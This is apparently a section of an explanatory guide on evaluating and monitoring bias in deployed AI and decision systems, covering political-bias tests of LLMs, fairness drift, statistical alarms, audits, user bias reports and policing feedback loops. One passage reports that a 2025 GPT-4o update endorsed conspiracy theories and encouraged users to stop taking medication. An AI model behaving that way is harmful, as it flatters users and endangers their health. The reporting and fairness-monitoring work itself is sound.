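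Companies use similar methods to measure political slant, which concerns viewpoints rather than protected groups. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including stating opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

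OpenAI then applied the same grading to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, only 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias. The same problem affects estimates of racial or gender bias, so a developer should also report the rate among conversations where the bias could plausibly appear.

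Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents a test of even-handedness, meaning that a model treats opposing views with equal depth and engagement. It uses pairs of opposing requests. eWeek's article *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care, then that it weakens it. Fortune (2025) reports these scores:

| Model | Even-handedness |
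|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude was both a grader and one of the models tested, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such an answer as equal treatment.

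A 2026 system card from Anthropic again covers even-handedness, along with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes about social groups. Fixed question sets like this make models easy to compare, but the questions may not resemble what users ask. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall makes this criticism of political quizzes for chatbots and suggests measuring how users perceive the answers. That would measure how biased a chatbot seems to users, but they may not notice a bias that appears only when someone compares thousands of answers.

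## Detecting when a deployed system becomes less fair

Fairness drift is a change over time in how differently a deployed system treats groups. It can happen without any change to the model. In an invented example, a lender approves applicants who score above 600, which lets in 60% of one group and 55% of another. The lender later raises the threshold to 650, and the approval rates drop to 40% and 25%, so the lower rate falls from 92% to 63% of the higher one. Drift can also occur when different people start using the system, when the operator retrains it on recent records, or when a vendor replaces the model behind a service without telling its customers.

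*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when the true rate of an outcome changes within groups, some fairness measures stay the same for an unchanged model while others change. For example, if benefit fraud becomes more common in one group, a model with unchanged hit and false positive rates will flag more of that group's claims. This could set off an alarm based on selection rates, but not one based on false positive rates.

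### How much fairness drifts in practice

Hospitals have long known that predictive models lose accuracy as patients and treatments change. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one sepsis model's alerts rose by 43%, and its operators temporarily switched it off. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities to investigate whether such changes affect some groups more than others. They built three models from the 2013 records to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They checked the models' predictions for each quarter from 2014 to 2023.

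All three models started 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, and the gap widened over the decade. But at the start, the models caught a smaller share of readmissions and pneumonia cases among women than among men (by 14 and 18 points, respectively), so the higher accuracy was not clearly an advantage for women. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell further for Black patients than for White patients. The readmission model became less accurate overall, but its racial gaps stayed stable.

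The researchers also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes in the whole patient population. The updates had different effects on the accuracy gap between women and men:

| Model | Updates in ten years | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | Brought it back to near its original size |
| Death | 2 | Reduced its growth |
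| Pneumonia | 4 | No detectable effect |

The gap between men and women in the pneumonia model narrowed because its predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. Updating the model helped men more and widened the gap again. An operator should therefore track each group's own figures as well as the difference between them. Davis and colleagues ran these models on old records and no surgeon relied on them, so the study shows how predictions drift but not how they affect patients.

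A model's fairness can change as soon as it is used on a new population. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), a model that predicted long hospital stays became slightly more accurate in a new setting (79.7%, up from 78.6%), but the accuracy gap between the sexes grew from about 1 percentage point to 2.7. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a model predicting prolonged opioid use that performed worse for some vulnerable groups after a similar move. Retraining did not remove the disparities.

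A model does not always become less fair over time. *Retiring Adult* (2021) trained an income model on US census survey data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell on most of the paper's prediction tasks, but the gaps in hit rates between groups stayed essentially constant.

The clearest evidence from a system in use concerns property tax. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes homes according to an assessor's estimate of their value and revises each area's estimates every three years. The estimates for cheaper homes tended to be too high relative to their sale prices, so their owners paid more than their share of the tax. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) measured how this distortion changed. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another typically had an estimate that was a 27% smaller share of its price. The gap narrowed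 to about 23% while the 2017 estimates were still in force, because prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods.

A new machine-learning system roughly halved the distortion in Chicago in 2021, but the same system made no detectable difference in the southern suburbs in 2023. Market changes had already corrected part of the problem there, and prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, which left the new estimates too high. Drift can also hurt owners of cheaper homes. Liu cites Detroit, where market values fell faster than assessments and the distortion became much worse.

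Liu concludes that audits should follow market movements rather than the calendar. This is practical for an assessor, who can continually compare estimates with new sale prices. Most operators have no such benchmark and must monitor their own system's decisions instead. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. *FMMO* (2026) reports that artificially shifting the age and race data going into a model barely changed its accuracy but raised false positive rates by about 33% for the protected group and 26% for the other.

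### Checking each time window separately

The simplest alarm measures the gap between groups over a fixed period, compares it with a limit, and starts again in the next. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one in SageMaker Clarify, its tool for detecting bias. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives the example of an operator who allows gaps between −0.1 and 0.1 and checks every two days. Clarify calculates the gap for each two-day period, along with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true gap. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

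Suppose a lender approves 60% of 200 applicants from one group and 45% of 200 from another. The gap is 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. Clarify would not raise an alert, because this interval overlaps the allowed range. With 1,000 applicants from each group at the same approval rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.11 to 0.19, which no longer overlaps that range, and Clarify would raise an alert.

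In the smaller sample, the best estimate is well outside the allowed range, and the overlap means only that there are too few applicants to be sure. AWS is therefore too generous in interpreting an overlap as a sign that the true gap is probably within the range. The method also assumes that the people in each window are typical of the system's users, which may not be true during a holiday or a short-lived event. And because each window is analysed without data from earlier ones, a moderate gap can persist for years without an alert.

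### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum alarm, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one period to the next. Narla uses this rule:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + gap − 0.11), with an alert when S_t exceeds 0.1

S_t is the running score after period t, and it starts at zero. The 0.11 is a tolerated gap of 0.1 plus 0.01 of slack, so that trivial excesses do not accumulate. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks does not offset later bad ones.

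A steady weekly gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 to the score each week:

| Week | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 (alert) |

A steady gap of 0.12 would never set off an alarm that compared each week separately with a limit of 0.15, but CUSUM takes 11 weeks to trigger an alert. CUSUM reacts faster to larger gaps, so a gap of 0.25 triggers an alert in the first week. A steady gap of 0.105 never triggers one because it falls within the slack.

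These settings come from a simulation of 21 combinations of model and dataset after a fairness correction, and Narla observed no drift in a real system. Nine combinations triggered an alert within two steps because their gaps were too wide from the start, which is a good reason to start monitoring on the day of release. Five more triggered an alert seven or eight steps after the simulated drift began. The other seven never did, including one whose gap grew from 0.01 to about 0.13, because too little excess had built up by the end of the simulation.

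The rule treats every weekly gap the same, however few people it is based on. If a fair system approves half of everyone and handles 50 people from each group a week, the measured gap will exceed 0.21 in about 3.6% of weeks by chance alone. Any such week triggers an alert immediately, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is at least 85%. With 200 people from each group a week, false alarms would be rare for the same system. An operator should set the slack and the alert level using its own group sizes instead of copying Narla's.

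### Error bounds that allow constant checking

An analyst who retests all the accumulated data every week at the usual 5% significance level has roughly a one-in-three chance of flagging a perfectly fair system as unfair at least once within a year.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that can avoid this problem. After each decision, the monitor updates its estimate of the gap and the error bounds around it. These bounds can be pointwise, with, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment, or uniform, with a 95% chance of containing it at all moments at once. With uniform bounds, the operator can look at any time and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

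Uniform bounds have to be wider. A crude way to get the same protection for 52 weekly checks is to use a 99.9% confidence interval for each check instead of a 95% one, which makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide. Henzinger and colleagues use more advanced methods that do not require a fixed number of checks. Their monitors update in less than a millisecond, so any delay in detection comes from waiting for enough decisions.

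The main drawback is the assumption that the system always makes decisions in the same way. The monitors are good at establishing that a stable system is unfair, but they can be slow to detect that a fair one has become unfair. If a system makes 9,000 decisions with no gap and then 1,000 with a gap of 0.2, the overall gap is only about 0.02. An operator can restart the monitor after each known update, but drift caused by new users has no obvious starting date. When the monitor lacks some relevant data, such as applicants' credit scores, Henzinger and colleagues also assume that the system has settled into a steady pattern.

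To compare the three alarms, suppose a lender tolerates a gap of 0.1 and sees 200 applicants from each of two groups every week. The table gives approximate results for this lender. The last row uses the crude 99.9% intervals on all the data collected so far.

| Alarm | Typical wait if the true gap is 0.14 | False alarms if the true gap is exactly 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weekly windows with 95% intervals | 8 weeks | About one every 40 weeks |
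| CUSUM with Narla's settings | 4 weeks | About one every 16 weeks |
| Bounds valid for all 52 checks | About 4 months | Less than a 5% chance in the whole year |

A gap at the limit is the hardest case. With groups this large, each of the three alarms would rarely go off if the true gap were zero. CUSUM suits a team that wants early warning and has time to investigate some false alarms. The stricter bounds are better when an alert has serious consequences, such as withdrawing the system or ending a vendor's contract. An operator can also use both.

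### Too many comparisons and too few people

An operator who follows ten groups on four measures has 40 comparisons to check. If each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% at every check. Dividing the 5% by 40 brings the overall chance back below 5%, but the operator then needs data on about twice as many people to detect the same gap. Choosing a few comparisons that can trigger an alert, and treating the others as background information, requires less data.

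Davis and colleagues tracked 11 measures for three models, by race and by sex, for a total of 66 gaps in the original models. They did not formally correct for testing so many gaps, but they used a significance level of 1% instead of 5%. At that level, chance alone would produce fewer than one false trend on average, so the widening accuracy gap between women and men in all three models is unlikely to be a fluke.

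Very small groups can produce enormous gaps in error rates. Narla tested models on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the largest gap between any two groups was 1.0, the maximum possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296.

A minimum of 30 is still low, because a rate of 50% measured on 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points. But if the operator leaves small groups out, nobody checks how the system treats them. Davis and colleagues had records of more than 1.7 million operations but could compare only Black and White patients by race, because the other groups became too small once the researchers divided the data into quarters. For such groups, an operator can combine several years of data or have someone review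 individual cases.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

An audit describes the model that the auditor examined, which the owner may replace before the report is finished. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, worked out when an audit can remain valid after an update. The owner tells the auditor what kind of model it might switch to, such as a neural network. The auditor then uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate the gap in selection rates and identify which possible new models would have the same gap, so the owner can switch to any of those without changing the result.

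The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how many different patterns of selection the possible models could produce across the groups. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many decisions. By the researchers' measure, estimating the gap never requires more information than learning to copy the whole model, and it can require less. But if the owner does not limit the new model's complexity, no sample is large enough.

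Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS and on a dataset of students' grades. In these tests, they replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). With 1,000 sampled decisions, their estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student data. An error of 2.3 points is tolerable when the limit is 10 points, unless the true gap is close to the limit.

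The method covers changes to the model, not changes in the people it assesses, and it depends on the owner being open about its plans. A simpler option for a customer whose vendor reveals nothing is to run a fixed set of past cases through the service regularly and compare the selection rates with previous results. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the rates comes from the service and not from changes in the customer's users.

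### Monitoring tools and what an alert means

AWS has recently reduced the ready-made options open to new customers. It closed Clarify to them on 30 July 2026, according to *Clarify availability change*, though existing customers can keep using it. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* announces the same for Model Monitor, which runs scheduled checks, and suggests open-source replacements. None of the seven packages listed there has fairness between groups as its stated focus. Users can calculate each group's results with Evidently AI, an open-source monitoring tool, and set their own limits. AWS's instructions describe an alert whenever the gap between groups crosses the limit but do not mention a confidence interval, so users should add one.

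*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a publicly available tool for fairness monitoring. An operator can write a rule such as "warn if the approval rates of two groups differ by more than 0.1" in a single line and apply it to a recent window or to the system's whole history. When data are scarce, the tool can pull both groups' rates towards the same value, which the operator chooses in advance. This prevents alarms based on three or four people, but it can also hide a real gap between the groups.

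The researchers tried the tool on the Google Play store's content moderation decisions from December 2025, taken from a public EU database. Software made over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content, but often less than 80% of those about German content. At weekends, the German figure approached 100%. A weekly average would have hidden this weekend rise, so the length of the time window matters as much as the limit. The data do not show which language group got better decisions.

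An alert also doesn't show what caused the change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. If the site is running a campaign aimed at older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed younger people's behaviour, the model needs retraining, and if a fault is corrupting the data, the engineers need to fix it. To tell these causes apart, they need records of campaigns, software changes and data errors alongside the fairness figures.

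Engineers who get too many unexplained alerts start to ignore them. Leest and colleagues found that teams often set alert thresholds by individual judgement and record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. A colleague who later takes over an alert may then not know what a normal week looks like.

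## Collecting reports of bias from users and affected people

Fairness alarms can only detect gaps that an operator has chosen to measure. People who use a system, or whose applications it assesses, sometimes notice problems nobody thought to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began posting answers in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that word of this problem spread unusually easily, because it affected all kinds of users and made for funny or alarming posts. Word of bias against a small group seldom spreads as easily.

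### What each channel can show

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers are the simplest channel for user reports, but people rarely press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%.

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't record how the chatbot would have answered someone else. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed the feedback buttons. They concluded that the design encourages quick, individual comments on performance and discourages users from discussing problems together. Companies may use the ratings to train later models, but a rating alone is weak evidence of how a system treats different groups.

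A complaint form collects the person's own account of what went wrong. In an appeal, somebody also has to re-examine the decision and may find that it was mistaken. An operator can compare how often appeals succeed in each group, but a high success rate may mean either that the system makes more mistakes about that group or that only its members with the strongest cases appeal.

Public incident databases collect reports of harms from many AI systems, mostly from news stories. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. A developer can learn from such entries about a kind of harm it had not considered, but not how often a particular system fails or for whom.

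Companies can also pay people to search for bias. The best-known example is Twitter's 2021 contest, which began with a user's complaint. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021), Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users then tested it with photos of people of different races, genders and ages. In *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021), Twitter says its own assessment confirmed that the tool did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021, Twitter began showing photos of standard shapes uncropped in its mobile app.

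The contest, called a bias bounty, followed that summer. For a week, anyone could examine the cropping code and compete for $7,000 in prizes. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports that the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the tool favoured younger, lighter and slimmer faces. According to 9to5Mac, other prizewinners found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic and light-skinned emoji over dark-skinned ones. The bounty revealed biases that the earlier complaints had not covered, but entrants chose what to look for, so their findings do not show how many users each bias affected.

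### One complaint, from receipt to ruling

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, had trouble getting into her online exams in the 2020–21 academic year. The university used Proctorio, an anti-cheating program that checked by webcam whether a student was present. *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, 2022) reports that she received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and repeatedly had to log in again during an exam. Another student might have believed the message about the lighting and never complained.

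The university took seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint. It then asked the supplier, which denied any discrimination and cited outside research that it had not published. The university also argued that nobody else had made a similar complaint about skin colour, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). But other students may have had the same problem without suspecting the cause, and the case continued only because Pocornie did not accept the university's answer.

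She took her complaint to the Institute instead. In December 2022, the Institute decided that she had shown enough evidence to presume discrimination. Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble, and research had found that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. Because she had no effective way to inspect the software, the Institute let her rely on this general research. It noted that the university's data did not adequately compare her with other students, and gave the university ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

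The final ruling came in October 2023, more than two years after the exams. The Institute accepted that other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses, explained the login problems. But it attributed the seven-month delay to racial discrimination, as Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports. The ruling was not binding, but the university apologised and promised to review how it handles complaints.

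The Institute cleared the software only in Pocornie's case. To find out whether Proctorio worked equally well for everyone, the university would have had to compare failed checks between students with darker and lighter skin. One complaint is a good reason to make that comparison, but not a substitute for it.

### A test that combines reports

In a related paper, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to combine reports as they arrive. The idea is to check whether a group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of the people the system affects. They tried three versions, and the one that best balanced speed and reliability works like this:

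1. List the groups and find each one's share of everyone affected, such as all loan applicants. This is its base share.
2. Choose a multiple, β. The test looks for groups whose share of reports is more than β times their base share.
3. Start every group's score at 1. After each report, raise the score of every group the reporter belongs to and lower the others.
4. Raise an alert for a group when its score reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of any false alarm.

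The rule for updating a score is:

new score = old score × [1 + λ × (x − β × base share)]

Here x is 1 if the reporter belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The score behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the group is over-represented. The size of the bet is λ, a number between 0 and 1 that the test adjusts as reports come in.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a lender's applicants, β is 1.5, and λ stays at 1 for simplicity. Each report from the group multiplies its score by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. With ten groups and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the alert level is 100. If 30% of reports come from the group, the score grows quickly:

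| Reports so far | From the group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 | 12 | 17 |
| 60 | 18 | 70 |
| 70 | 21 | 142 (alert) |

If only 15% of reports came from the group, the gains and losses would cancel out on average (0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1). The chance of the score ever reaching 100 would then be at most 1%, no matter how long the lender collected reports or how often it checked the score.

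An alert shows that a group files more than its share of reports, which is not the same as suffering more harm. To get from one to the other, the lender has to assume something about how readily the group reports:

group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b

The number b is an upper limit on the group's reports per actual harm, relative to the average. If the group in the example files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, it suffers harm at least 1.2 times as often as average (1.5 ÷ 1.25). If it might file 1.5 times as many, the alert doesn't prove that it suffers any extra harm. Underreporting is more worrying, because a group that suffers harm twice as often as average but reports it half as readily will file exactly its share of reports, and the test will almost certainly miss it.

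### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first applied the test to real reports about COVID-19 vaccines, which doctors later found could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in young men. In the United States, patients, health workers and manufacturers send reports of suspected side effects to a national database. The researchers took the reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they arrived, and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May.

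This is an impressive result from so few reports, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that doctors' early case reports could have pointed to myocarditis at the time. The law also requires health workers and manufacturers to submit some reports to the database, whereas a channel for reporting AI bias may depend entirely on volunteers.

The second trial concerned discrimination. Journalists at *The Markup* had found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Since no reports existed, Dai, Gradu and colleagues simulated them, using about 183,000 applicants whom three large lenders had refused. The harm they wanted to detect was a refusal despite healthy finances, meaning low debts relative to income. They compared 115 combinations of race, sex and age, and varied who was most likely to report. The table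 gives the average number of reports before the first alert:

| Who was most likely to report | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 9,977 |
| Applicants with the weakest finances | 403 | 4,629 |

On average, the first group the test flagged had actually suffered this harm 1.65 to 1.98 times as often as applicants overall. The test worked even when the people most eager to report were those with weak finances, whose refusals did not count as harm. A faster version was less reliable. In one setting, it raised its first alert after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged suffered only 1.05 times the average rate of harm.

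A low β lets the operator detect problems sooner, and the operator can raise it later to see how strong the evidence is. But in the simulation, an applicant's readiness to report depended only on their finances. The test is weakest when members of a group distrust lenders and don't report problems, and the researchers did not simulate that case.

### Who complains

The best measurements of under-reporting come from city services. New Yorkers can report damaged trees and other problems to the city, which uses the reports to decide what to inspect. If a neighbourhood sends few reports, it may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell these apart using repeat reports. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and the speed at which others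 follow shows how readily people report it. In the simplest version:

reporting rate = further reports ÷ total days observed after the first reports

average wait for a first report = 1 ÷ reporting rate

For example, if residents send 100 further reports over a combined 400 days, the rate is 0.25 a day, so a new problem goes unreported for four days on average.

The researchers applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about street trees. They estimated these average waits for problems of similar severity:

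| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Damage involving roots, sewers or pavements | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People also reported problems faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more White residents. A city that answers reports in the order they arrive will therefore serve these neighbourhoods sooner, even if its staff treat every report alike.

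Counting repeat reports works only when several unrelated people see the same problem. A loan refusal usually has only one witness, so there are no repeat reports to count. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) instead compared complaints about problems inside New York homes, such as a lack of heat or hot water, across buildings in similar physical condition. It found that residents of some neighbourhoods complained less than expected. Income, household type and command of English were all associated with the difference.

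An AI operator could have staff re-examine a random sample of decisions, identify the mistaken ones, and check how many of the people affected had complained. Suppose 20% of wrongly refused applicants in one group had complained, but only 5% in another. If the two groups made equal numbers of justified complaints, the second group would have had four times as many wrongful refusals.

### Who notices bias

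People cannot report a bias they do not notice. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran three online experiments with 769 people, using a prototype system that recognised facial expressions. Some participants saw training images in which the happy faces were White and the sad faces were Black. Others saw training images of only White people. The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

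Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias. They generally noticed it only when the system performed worse on Black faces than on White ones. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and White participants, Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. An operator that hears mainly from people unaffected by a bias may therefore receive no reports of it.

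Ordinary users seldom see training data, so their reaction to a system's mistakes matters more for reporting bias. Study participants could see how the system treated both races, but a job or loan applicant sees only their own result, and a refusal looks the same whether it was fair or not.

People are better at noticing bias when they can make comparisons themselves. Penn State found that entrants in its Bias-a-Thon, a contest for ordinary users, could uncover chatbot biases that other people could reproduce. Chatbot users can change the name in a prompt and ask again, but a rejected applicant can't retest a decision this way, so the organisation that holds everyone's results has to make the comparison.

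### What makes a channel useful

A reporting channel has to be open to everyone the system affects. Recruitment software, for example, may treat applicants unfairly, although its users are recruiters. The reporting form should ask what happened, when, and why the person thinks it was unfair. The operator can add the model's version and score from its own log. Questions about race or disability should be optional, although Dai, Gradu and colleagues' test needs this information from reporters. The test also needs each group's share of all the people affected.

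Somebody then has to look at the reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the companies, which must respond, so its process focuses on individual cases. Researchers who later analysed the complaints together found worrying trends. Staff at the vaccine database, by contrast, routinely look for side effects that people report unusually often. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that the organisation running a channel should also decide in advance what pattern of reports will lead to action, such as investigating or returning to an earlier model.

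Majority votes are a poor way to decide which reports deserve action. Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies that had asked users to look for bias (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2022). The practitioners warned that a vote can hide the bias they are looking for. If nine testers see nothing wrong with an image and the only tester from the group it stereotypes objects, that tester is outvoted. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system in which users compare a model's outputs, discuss one another's findings and verify them before practitioners receive a structured report. The discussion gives a tester in the minority a chance to persuade others. The researchers tested the system through a three-week user study and interviews, but did not measure whether any model became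 fairer.

What happens to a report depends partly on who runs the reporting channel. A developer has the records and can change the system, but it can also ignore the reports. Deng and colleagues' interviewees mentioned fear of bad publicity, legal and privacy concerns, and pressure for profit. An outside organisation is freer to publish, but it usually lacks the records and may run out of money. A customer that uses the system is in between. For example, one hospital system collects clinicians' reports of mistakes by an AI note-taking tool, and can pass them to the supplier or change how its own staff use the tool.

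### Whether reports make systems fairer

Reports of bias have led companies to change their systems, but there is little evidence on whether those changes make the systems fairer. The clearest case involving bias between groups is Twitter's image-cropping tool. After users complained, Twitter confirmed the problem and responded by using the tool less rather than making its choices fairer. Few companies could respond to bias in a system that decides who gets a loan by using it less.

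Other cases are harder to interpret. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation collected reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. A project called FairFare gathered pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps. Dai, Raji and colleagues credit it with influencing legislation, but the project concerned low pay, not unequal treatment of protected groups.

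In the June 2026 version of their paper, Dai, Raji and colleagues wrote that they knew of no AI system in mainstream use with a channel for collecting individual reports, combining them and acting on the result. A company could test such a channel by introducing it for some customers before others and comparing the gaps in how the system treats different groups with and without it. It would have to measure those gaps separately from the reports, because a channel that people trust may attract more complaints even while the system is improving.

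## When feedback makes a system more biased

Self-reinforcing feedback, in which a system's outputs shape its later data, can start in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops into five types, according to which part of the process a decision changes. In lending, for example, a customer predicted to be risky may have to pay a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, and a default then seems to confirm the prediction.

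Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can preserve a bias, increase it or reduce it. Bias can grow when a system collects data only from places it already monitors, when it influences the people who supply its labels, or when it learns from users' approval.

### Data collected only where the system looks

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers discover crime only where they go, so a district with more patrols produces more records, which then attract more patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls.

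Suppose a police force covers districts A and B, and the urn starts with the same number of balls for each. Every patrol follows three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, patrol the district it stands for, and put the ball back.
2. In district A, the officer has a 10% chance of discovering an incident. In district B, the chance is 12%.
3. After a discovery, add another ball for that district.

District B has 54.5% of the crime (12 ÷ 22), so it should get 54.5% of the patrols. But its share of new discoveries also depends on how many patrols it already gets:

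B's share of discoveries = (B's patrols × 12%) ÷ (B's patrols × 12% + A's patrols × 10%)

When patrols are equal, this gives 54.5%, the right answer. Once B gets 54.5% of the patrols, however, it produces 59.0% of the discoveries. The software counts B's higher rate again in every round because it never divides the discoveries by the number of patrols. The drift is easiest to see in a simpler version, where the force divides 1,000 patrols a month according to the previous month's discoveries alone:

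| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | B's share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 455 | 545 | 59.0% |
| 3 | 410 | 590 | 63.3% |
| 6 | 287 | 713 | 74.9% |
| 12 | 119 | 881 | 89.9% |
| 24 | 15 | 985 | 98.8% |

The urn moves much more slowly because it keeps every old ball. If it starts with ten balls for each district and chance gives neither an advantage, B's share takes roughly 30,000 patrols to reach 72%. But Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with the higher rate eventually gets practically all the patrols, however small the difference in rates.

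If the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn does not tend to correct an imbalance in the old records. Suppose past over-policing has left 60 balls for A and 20 for B. On average, A will keep getting 75% of the patrols, although the right share is 50%. Police who once watched a minority neighbourhood too closely could therefore keep doing so, and the records would seem to justify it.

Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because they come from both districts wherever the patrols are. If reports and discoveries count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, the model's formula gives B 56.8% of the patrols, close to the correct 54.5%. It is doubtful that residents report crime at its true rate, since people in some neighbourhoods report problems much sooner than people in others, as the New York tree data showed.

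### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues' correction discounts discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. Suppose B gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and A gets 100. Officers make 108 discoveries in B and 10 in A, so B appears to have 92% of the crime. The software then randomly discards 90% of B's discoveries and 10% of A's, the same percentages as their shares of the patrols. On average, 10.8 discoveries remain for B and 9 for A, which gives B 54.5% of the crime, the correct share. Dividing each district's discoveries by its share of the patrols gives the same result without discarding any data.

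The researchers tested the correction in a simulation of two districts in Oakland, California, based on estimates of drug use. One district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the simulation used only officers' discoveries and no correction, that district ended up with all the patrols. With the correction, the split settled near the true proportion. The correction also helped in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, although its predictions remained noisy.

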